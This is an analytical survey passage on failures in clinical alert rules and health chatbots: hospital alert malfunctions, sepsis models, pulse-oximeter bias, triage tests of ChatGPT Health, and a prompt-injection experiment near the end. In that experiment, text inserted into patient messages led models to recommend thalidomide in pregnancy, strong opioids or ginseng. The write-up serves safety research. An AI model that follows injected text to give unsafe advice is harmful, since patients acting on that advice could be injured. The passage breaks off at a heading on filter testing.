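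In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered 82 malfunctions through interviews, an online form and searches of alert logs. They analysed the 68 they could classify, which came from 14 American sites. The most frequent causes included "build errors", where an analyst entered a correct design wrongly, and "conceptualization errors", where the design itself left something out. New codes for drugs and tests were the next most common cause.

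Many build errors, such as a wrong age limit, make a rule fail on the patients it was designed for rather than on unusual ones. The new codes are closer to the distribution shifts described earlier, because a correct rule becomes wrong when the data change. One medical centre had an alert for patients who had taken carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, for a year without a test of its level in the blood. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, the centre added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the rule, so doctors got reminders for the other brands but not for Equetro. A change to a laboratory code can have the opposite effect. If the rule does not include the new code, doctors may keep getting reminders for a test that the patient has already had.

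In Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*, David Bates, who worked on both studies, attributes most of the problems to events inside hospitals, such as a changed identifier or an edited rule. He therefore argues that more regulation of vendors would do little good. The larger collection only partly supports him, because it also contains many defects in the record software itself. These almost always appeared during upgrades, and hospitals had to work around them or vendors had to patch them. A hospital can test its alerts after an upgrade, but it may not have access to the code that caused the problem.

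Researchers who searched three bibliographic databases in April 2022 found only 28 articles on malfunctions of rule-based software, which together described 130 malfunctions. To classify them, the researchers had to add three causes to an existing scheme: organisational policy, faulty hardware and the source of the data. They found no reported malfunctions in systems built on the newer shared standards for connecting decision software to patient records. They also found little research on such systems, which may explain the absence of reports.

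### Tessa

Language models add another way for a rule to stop applying. Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Specialists had written its replies in advance, so the script served as an allowlist. In May 2023 an activist with a history of an eating disorder reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including to cut calories. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association soon took the chatbot offline.

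The association and its vendor gave different accounts of how this happened. The chief executive of Cass, the company that ran the software, told NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, and that the association's contract covered the change. The association's chief executive said that nobody had told the association about the change, and that it would not have approved it. She also said that the specialists would never have written such advice into the script.

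The accounts conflict over who knew and who agreed, but they are compatible on the technical cause. The association had relied on experts to approve every reply before any user could receive it. Once the software could compose its own replies, some reached users without that approval, and even an entirely sound original script would not have prevented this. If Cass's date is right, the feature had been in place for months before the complaint that ended the service. As in most of the hospital cases, a user reported the problem.

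### Missing rates and unnoticed failures

To calculate how often rules fail, researchers would need to know how many rules were in use and how long they were monitored. A collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 sites includes neither figure. Official reporting has also had large gaps. When the Therac-25 accidents began, American law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report dangerous malfunctions of medical devices. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

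The number of harmed patients is also hard to estimate from the number of missing alerts. The Boston lead reminder could fire several times for one child in a single visit, so the 176,708 missing alerts involved far fewer children. Some of their doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder. The published literature describes possible effects on patient care for only 29 of the 130 malfunctions it reports.

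Bates calls the known malfunctions the "tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, although nobody can tell from reports alone how many others exist. When Wright and colleagues examined alert logs from four organisations for their larger collection, they found several malfunctions that the organisations had not known about. But they looked for sudden jumps, spikes and dips. Their method, like statistical monitoring of alert counts, can miss a rule that has left out a group of patients since the day the hospital installed it, because the omission causes no change in the count.

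## Hospital studies of rules under changed patients, sensors and orders

The Boston reminders failed because of changes to the rules or to the software and codes they relied on. A rule can also start to behave differently when the patients change but the software stays the same, as many American hospitals found in the spring of 2020.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection causes organs to fail. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and a clinical rule alerts staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected these scores from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned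 the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of alerts a day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from about 9% to 21%.

Wong and colleagues attribute the higher percentage to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. By a rough calculation from their figures, the cancellations alone could have raised it to at most 14%. That assumes none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, so the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 6,634 patients. The additional 410 alerts a day need another explanation, such as sicker patients or a change in what staff recorded about them.

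Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The pause coincided with a rise in alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody can tell from their data how many of the extra alerts were false. Some researchers have nonetheless called the alerts spurious and blamed the changed patient population.

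Many of the alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022, and found that 28.2% of patients who tested positive for the virus had sepsis associated with it. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis. But pausing the alerts also removed them for patients with bacterial sepsis.

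### The sepsis models in use now

The alerts in the COVID-19 study came from the first version of the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of this version and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

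In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the team found the threshold at each one where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

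| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have more false alarms if it adopted Michigan's threshold of 14. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, which may account for some of the difference, but a hospital still can't use another hospital's threshold without testing it on its own patients. Even with a locally chosen threshold, at least 74% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

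The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the model's performance. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

In August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second.

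Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently from March to August 2024 in nine hospitals at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence care. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and between 0.85 and 0.94 under three common definitions. The team found no decline during the study, but it lasted only five and a half months and included no new epidemic, so it did not test the model severely.

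The overall AUROC of 0.89 also depends on the mix of patients. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without an admission, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUROC was only 0.75. If mildly ill patients started going elsewhere, the overall AUROC could fall even though the model worked as well as before on every type of patient.

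### Changed patients or changed care

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the two periods. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals had different patients, but they also changed whom they admitted and how they treated them. The 43% rise in alerts includes the effects of all these changes.

Medical records reflect both a patient's condition and the decisions of staff, so better patient data would not fully separate the two. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the doctor's order mattered more to a model's predictions than the test result. The first version of the Epic model also used antibiotics as a predictor. If doctors began ordering more tests and antibiotics for every patient with a fever, scores could rise even though patients were no sicker than before.

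The definition of sepsis also makes accuracy hard to measure. In the 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff cultured a body fluid and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient can then meet the definition, which makes the alert count as correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats does not count as a case, so the model's failure to flag that patient does not count as an error.

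Wong and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no significant difference. That makes a large new effect unlikely. But all four health systems had previously used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may already have included some of the same effect.

Death rates are harder to influence by labelling, but they change for many reasons at once. In the Massachusetts hospitals that Shappell and colleagues studied, mortality from sepsis associated with the coronavirus fell from 33.4% to 14.9% between the first and last quarters of the study, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. Better treatment, vaccination, milder variants of the virus or the admission of less severely ill patients could explain the fall. A hospital that had installed a new alert during that period might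 have wrongly attributed some of the fall to the alert.

Much of the evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from non-randomised studies, in which the groups with and without alerts could also have differed in their patients or in other aspects of their care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. In another review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, only six of the 36 studies were randomised.

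Randomly assigning patients or wards to have alerts or not during the same weeks would address most of these problems, since an epidemic would affect both groups. Running an old and a new model silently side by side would at least allow a fair comparison. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to do this, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Oxygen thresholds and skin colour

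Unlike a sepsis score, which combines many facts about a patient, some rules depend on a single measurement, such as a pulse oximeter reading. Pulse oximeters estimate the percentage of a patient's blood carrying oxygen by shining two beams of light through tissue, usually a finger. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups* explains that skin pigment presumably alters how the light is absorbed, and that researchers reported errors in patients with pigmented skin as early as 1990.

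During the pandemic, doctors used oxygen thresholds to decide how severe a case was and which treatments to give. Suppose a rule recommends a drug when the reading is below 94%. If a patient's sensor reads 3 points too high, the patient qualifies only when their true level is below 91%, so they have to be sicker than others to qualify. If their true level settles at 92%, the sensor reads 95% and the rule never recommends the drug, even though the hospital applies the same threshold to everyone.

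Researchers measure such errors by comparing the reading with an arterial blood sample. "Occult hypoxaemia" usually means a true oxygen saturation below 88% with a reading above 92%. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study by Henry and colleagues of 26,603 intensive-care patients. The condition occurred in 3.6% of White patients, 6.2% of Black patients, and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients.

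The average errors are much smaller than the 3 points in the example. In surgical data that the same review attributes to Burnett and colleagues, readings were on average 0.6 points too high for Black patients and 0.2 points too low for White patients. The errors also varied more among Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points compared with 6.3 for White patients. Some patients can therefore have large errors even when the average error is less than one point, and these large errors keep a seriously ill person above the threshold.

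Fawzy and colleagues studied how pulse oximeter errors affected COVID-19 treatment. Relative to White patients, the devices overestimated oxygen saturation by an average of 1.2% in Black patients and 1.1% in Hispanic patients, figures that *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* also cites. According to a later paper from the group, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, the overestimates delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients were eligible for treatments with oxygen thresholds. The evidence for this delay is less direct than for the sensor error because the researchers predicted arterial oxygen levels with a statistical model.

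Raising the threshold for everyone would catch more patients with falsely normal readings, but it would also lead to treating more people who don't need the drug. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would be crude, because the studies in the review's table used self-reported race, which is only loosely related to skin colour, and because errors vary widely within each group. A more accurate sensor would avoid the trade-off between missing patients and treating people unnecessarily.

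The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. Many applications to the agency contain no sign of such testing. Sleep Review reports on a study of the agency's clearance summaries, which found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the 2013 guidance.

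In January 2025 the FDA proposed new guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. According to MedTech Dive, the draft recommends at least 150 participants in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter in each. The recommendations are not binding, and in June 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft.

Some manufacturers are acting before the final version is out. Philips (2026) announced the clearance of a sensor and reported that its accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between light-skinned and dark-skinned test groups. Hospitals will still have older sensors for some time, and their rules usually receive only the sensor's reading, with no indication of how reliable it is for a particular patient.

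### Alerts that depend on where the user logged in

Rules can also rely on the wrong location of care. Some alerts, such as the earlier one for stroke patients, run in only one department. In Epic's software, users choose a location when they log in, and a rule can use this choice to determine whether an alert is relevant.

The location a user selects at login becomes outdated if they move. For example, an anaesthetist may log in at the pain clinic in the morning and work in the operating theatre in the afternoon without changing the setting. An alert restricted to people logged in at the operating theatre would then not appear, even though the anaesthetist and the patient are both there.

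Salmasian, Rubins and Bates (2022), in *Using the Electronic Health Record User Context in Clinical Decision Support Criteria*, measured how often the login location matched the patient's location in 143,337 outpatient orders from one large health system in January and February 2020. The two locations were identical for 81% of orders. Also counting cases where the user had chosen a broader department or the same specialty raised the figure to 92%.

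The match was exact for 98% of nurses' orders, 79% of senior doctors' orders and 49% of orders by resident physicians, who are still in training and rotate between departments. Salmasian and colleagues also found 36,894 cases in which a user whose login matched one patient's location then placed an order for a patient elsewhere. In 84% of these cases, the user did not update the login.

At the time, 277 of the health system's 929 active alerts used the login location. All 277 also used the patient's location or the user's role, but this may not help much. If a rule requires all its conditions to be true, an outdated login location can stop the alert even when the other information is correct.

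The study did not count missed alerts, so the 19% of orders without an exact match is not a miss rate. Some of those orders would not have triggered an alert anyway. The results also cover only outpatients. Salmasian and colleagues excluded inpatients because the locations matched far less often for them. One reason is that consultants and pharmacists log in under a service, such as "cardiology consult", that is not a physical place.

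### Test orders for hospital software

A hospital can measure misses directly by entering orders it knows to be dangerous. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys American hospitals about safety, runs a national test of this kind. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its own record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes whether the software warns about each order or blocks it. Experts based almost all the dangerous orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died.

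The test also contains harmless control orders, so a hospital can't get a high score with software that warns about everything. The test disqualifies hospitals that get too many alerts on these orders or take more than six hours. Less than 1% of participants are disqualified each year for either reason.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals between 2009 and 2018. The average share of dangerous orders that hospitals caught rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. They caught 98.4% of orders for a drug to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2% of orders made dangerous by the patient's diagnosis.

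The sample probably makes American hospitals look better than they are, since participation was voluntary and hospitals that care about safety are more likely to take part. An order also counts as caught whenever the software responded, even if a doctor would have dismissed the warning. On the other hand, a pharmacist might stop an order that the software missed, although some of the original patients were harmed despite a pharmacist's review.

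These averages also depend on the mix of orders in the test, so a hospital where many patients have several diagnoses could do considerably worse than its score suggests.

Hospitals usually buy their drug rules from a specialist company and then decide which alerts to switch on. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested one such product, Medi-Span, with every alert enabled and compared its results with those of hospitals that used it. Two of the researchers worked for the product's manufacturer. The table shows the share of dangerous orders caught in 2018.

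| Reason the order is dangerous | Product with all alerts on | Average hospital using it |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| All tested categories | 94% | 65.7% |

The product could detect every order that was dangerous because of the patient's age, but the hospitals' systems caught fewer than a quarter of them. Co and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how hospitals configured the product. The brand of record software explained about 0.1% of the variation in the hospitals' overall scores.

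The comparison does not show that hospitals should turn on every alert, because it omits the false alarm rate of the product with all alerts enabled. A hospital may have turned off age warnings because most of them were needless, and also lost the few that were useful.

The test is still in use, though its content and scoring have changed since 2020. Nearly 3,000 hospitals used it in 2024, and Co and colleagues put recent overall compliance with basic good practice at about 75%. Results remain weaker for orders that would harm a fetus or that need a lower dose because of poor kidney function.

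## Experiments on health chatbots: ordinary changes of wording and hostile text

Researchers test health chatbots by sending them invented cases and comparing the replies with doctors' judgements, much as the Leapfrog test checks hospital software. They can also change one detail in a case and send it again to see whether the reply changes.

### The missing crisis message

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report on 960 responses collected over three days.

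Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes (short written cases), two for each of 30 scenarios. One contained only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The team sent the chatbot each vignette in 16 forms, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone close to the patient had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. Every message started a new conversation. The chatbot had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

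ChatGPT Health also has a guardrail for users at risk of suicide, a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 crisis line. One vignette described a 27-year-old who wanted help after weeks of suicidal thoughts, including thoughts of an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results.

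Normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer, and the chatbot's written advice did not become less urgent. All 32 responses told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one of the two levels of urgency the doctors had accepted for this case. One response to the longer message explained that the blood tests did not suggest a medical cause for the suicidal thoughts. The model had therefore not simply overlooked these thoughts, and the failure was in the guardrail.

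The team then added five scenarios about suicidal thoughts, for a total of seven scenarios and 14 vignettes, which seem to include both versions of the overdose case. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10. If all 14 patients should have seen it, the guardrail missed 71% of the vignettes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that the banner was "inverted", appearing more reliably for patients at lower risk. In three of the scenarios the patient had a method in mind, which usually indicates greater danger. The banner appeared for one of the six vignettes based on these scenarios and for three of the other eight. But if the banner had appeared for four of the 14 vignettes at random, there would have been about a 40% chance that at most one of the four was among those six. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the banner appeared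 more reliably for patients at lower risk, though they are good evidence that it was unreliable.

The researchers could observe the product only from outside, so the cause is unknown. A separate program may scan the user's message, and a block of laboratory values could have made the warning signs less prominent. The program may instead scan the model's answer, which changed when the message included blood tests, or the model itself may decide when to show the banner. Each cause would need a different fix.

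According to Medical Economics, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers all of ChatGPT, and seven invented scenarios cannot show how many of those people would see the banner.

### Emergencies and minor illnesses

For half of the 60 vignettes, the doctors agreed on a single correct level of urgency. ChatGPT Health did best on the two middle levels.

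| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses with the correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergency cases, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. In each of the 33, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

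These 64 responses come from only two clinical scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the chatbot under-triaged the patient in none of its 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the chatbot would miss an emergency among its actual users.

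Some of the explanations given with the asthma answers described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing. The sign was then discounted because the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it did not change the recommendation.

For patients who could safely stay at home, 95.3% of responses recommended too much care when the message contained only symptoms and history, compared with 34.4% when it also included findings such as test results. With a sore throat, for example, a negative strep test made it reasonable to wait. For emergencies, 46.9% of responses recommended too little care without the findings and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing test results from messages might have restored the crisis banner for one patient, but it would have made the advice for minor illnesses much worse.

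Comments from friends and family had a smaller effect. In vignettes for which the doctors had accepted either of two adjacent levels, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone had commented on the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody had. Nearly all the shifted recommendations were still at a level the doctors had accepted. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but the data were compatible with an under-triage rate up to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

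### OpenAI's reply and the effect of answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and was misleading about real-world performance. In a statement to Medical Economics, the company also argued that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for making a recommendation from a single message.

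This is a reasonable objection to the triage results, because the test message told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. It is less persuasive about the crisis banner, because both versions of the overdose case used a single message, so the lack of follow-up questions cannot explain why the banner appeared for only one. The banner might have appeared later in a longer conversation, but a person in crisis may not continue beyond the first answer.

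In a 2026 preprint, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much the format matters. They sent the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic form of each vignette, without comments from friends or obstacles to care. They could not test ChatGPT Health or its banner because it was not available in their region.

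The team tried four formats, using either the original wording or a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and asking for either a letter standing for one of the four levels or an ordinary written answer.

| Wording and answer format | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
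| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of the emergencies varied threefold. Many written answers gave advice that depended on information the patient did not yet have. For suspected ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. Two language models scored the written answers by their main recommendation and often placed this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. When the six models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

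Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all of their written answers, but in 0 to 24% of responses when they had to choose a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that a new format produces a new answer, so their results cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

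Doctors also disagree about whether the asthma case was an emergency. The physician who checked a sample of the results for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think it clearly was. Three Mount Sinai physicians had classified it as one after reviewing clinical guidelines, and Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whom the chatbot under-triaged. If the asthma label is wrong, 28 of the 33 errors were not errors, leaving five in 32 ketoacidosis responses. The 52% figure therefore depends on the asthma label, though one physician's dissent is not enough to settle whether the label is right.

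When the six models received the original message, they made all their emergency errors on the asthma case without test results. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in the same basic form, and its accuracy on all 60 was 80.0%, close to the other models' 81.8%. These results give little reason to think that ChatGPT Health was unusually bad at triage, but they provide no evidence about the crisis banner.

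### Newer models

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team plans to evaluate updated versions of ChatGPT Health. No retest appears to have been published yet, so the crisis banner results describe one version, tested once in its first week.

OpenAI has since changed both the models and the product. In June 2026 it claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). It has also announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Medical records contain many normal test results, so if such results still suppress the banner, users who share their records could be especially likely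 to miss it.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose chatbots recognise psychiatric emergencies. The 112 vignettes covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too cautious.

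The reasoning in the missed emergencies was similar to the reasoning in the asthma answers. The chatbots often described a severe decline in the patient's condition but recommended less urgent care because a standard sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. They reported high confidence in all 23 of these answers.

These results do not show whether the ChatGPT Health banner now works, because Weilnhammer and colleagues scored the chatbots' advice, not any separate crisis message. The conditions were also fairly favourable to the chatbots. Language models wrote both the cases and the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and each included every relevant fact. A distressed person may write much less or leave out the most important fact.

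A study of lung and breathing problems comes closer to ordinary use. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026) put 150 questions, 50 of which described emergencies, to three chatbots through their public websites. They asked each question twice, in separate conversations, and the chatbots answered in free text. Two respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

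| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies with acceptable advice on urgency | 42 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Emergencies reported as under-triaged | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Questions with consistent advice both times | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The emergency counts do not add up. For ChatGPT-5.5, 46 of the 50 answers are counted as either acceptable or under-triage. The other four cannot have recommended too much care, because these questions already called for the most urgent level. At most two could have lacked a recommendation, because Xiao and colleagues report only two such answers from ChatGPT-5.5 across all 150 questions in that round. If the count of acceptable answers is right, the chatbot under-triaged at least six emergencies, not the four reported. The counts for the other two chatbots have the same problem.

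Even with reliable counts, the difference between 8% under-triage for ChatGPT-5.5 and 52% for ChatGPT Health would not show that the technology had improved sixfold, because it could come from the models, the cases or the scoring. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two emergency scenarios in 64 variations and required the chatbot to choose a level. Xiao and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots, not ChatGPT Health, and used 50 different emergency questions, free-text answers and a five-level scale.

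When the 150 questions were repeated word for word, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that differed in a clinically important way for nine of them. In an experiment that changes one detail, a single changed answer may therefore be random variation. Random variation can't plausibly explain the crisis banner, which appeared in all 16 responses to one version of a case and in none of the 16 responses to the other.

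### Text inserted to mislead the model

Concern about hostile inputs in medicine is older than today's chatbots. In the 2019 article *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues discussed alterations to medical images that a person would not notice but that would change a program's diagnosis. They compared this to strategic billing, in which healthcare providers choose codes with payment in mind. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in medical images and found that all four 2024 models they attacked were susceptible.

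*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of inserting text into conversations between a simulated patient and a model. Each of the 12 scenarios included a treatment that the model should not recommend. In one, the patient was pregnant and nauseous, and the treatment was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. Others involved strong opioids for minor pain or red ginseng for a patient with cancer.

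The main experiment used three small commercial models. The researchers ran each model through every scenario three times with inserted text and three times without it, which gave 108 dialogues of each kind. In the altered dialogues, they added misleading text to the patient's question about treatment, at the third turn, before it reached the model. They then checked the model's main recommendation, at the fourth turn, for unsafe advice. The patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, and the researchers checked at the sixth whether the unsafe advice had persisted.

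| Model | Unsafe advice at the fourth turn | Unsafe advice at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

Without the inserted text, the models gave unsafe advice at the fourth turn in four of 108 dialogues. The paper's breakdown by type of scenario contains only one such case, but either figure is much lower than the one with the inserted text. The safety question helped somewhat, especially with Claude 3 Haiku, but a patient who asked it would still have received unsafe advice in most of the altered dialogues.

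Some of the unsafe advice at the sixth turn appeared even without the inserted text. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 dialogues with the inserted text still contained unsafe advice at that turn, as did 10 of 36 without it, although Lee and colleagues call the advice in those 10 only mildly inappropriate. In the other scenarios, dialogues without the inserted text contained almost no unsafe advice.

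The overall success rate of 94% also combines very different harms. Five of the 12 scenarios were about red ginseng, which the models recommended in all 45 of the altered dialogues about it. Ginseng is usually much less dangerous than thalidomide in pregnancy, which Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend in all three attempts. Lee and colleagues also break the results down by level of harm, but the number of dialogues at the two highest levels does not match their list of scenarios. The figures for those two levels may have been swapped. The totals are consistent with the rest of the paper and are safer to use.

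In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time with the text inserted at the start of the conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe advice in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave it in four of five. None of them gave it in five runs without the inserted text. The experiment shows that larger models could fail in this way, but five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Unsafe advice in five of five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. The experiment also used only one scenario, so it doesn't show how these models handle other drugs.

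Lee and colleagues did not test Grok, DeepSeek or any of the newer models from the triage studies, including GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their results therefore can't show whether newer models resist inserted text better.

An attacker would also need a way to alter a real patient's messages, and the experiment did not estimate how often that could happen. No clinician reviewed the advice, though one might in a hospital. The experiment tested the models' own safeguards and provides little evidence about additional filters, which other researchers have tested as separate components.

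Lee and colleagues argue that preventing the insertion should be the main defence, because the resulting advice can be hard to tell from a model's normal output. This is convincing for ginseng, because recommending it may look like ordinary, if poor, advice. The argument is weaker for thalidomide, because software could check the answer against a list of drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, provided it knew the patient was pregnant and could identify the drug.

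## Tests of filters placed around medical language models

Lee and colleagues attacked models that had no separate filter in front of them. Many developers add one, and they have to test it because the theorems on filtering can't show how often it will fail.

### Testing a filter alone and with a model

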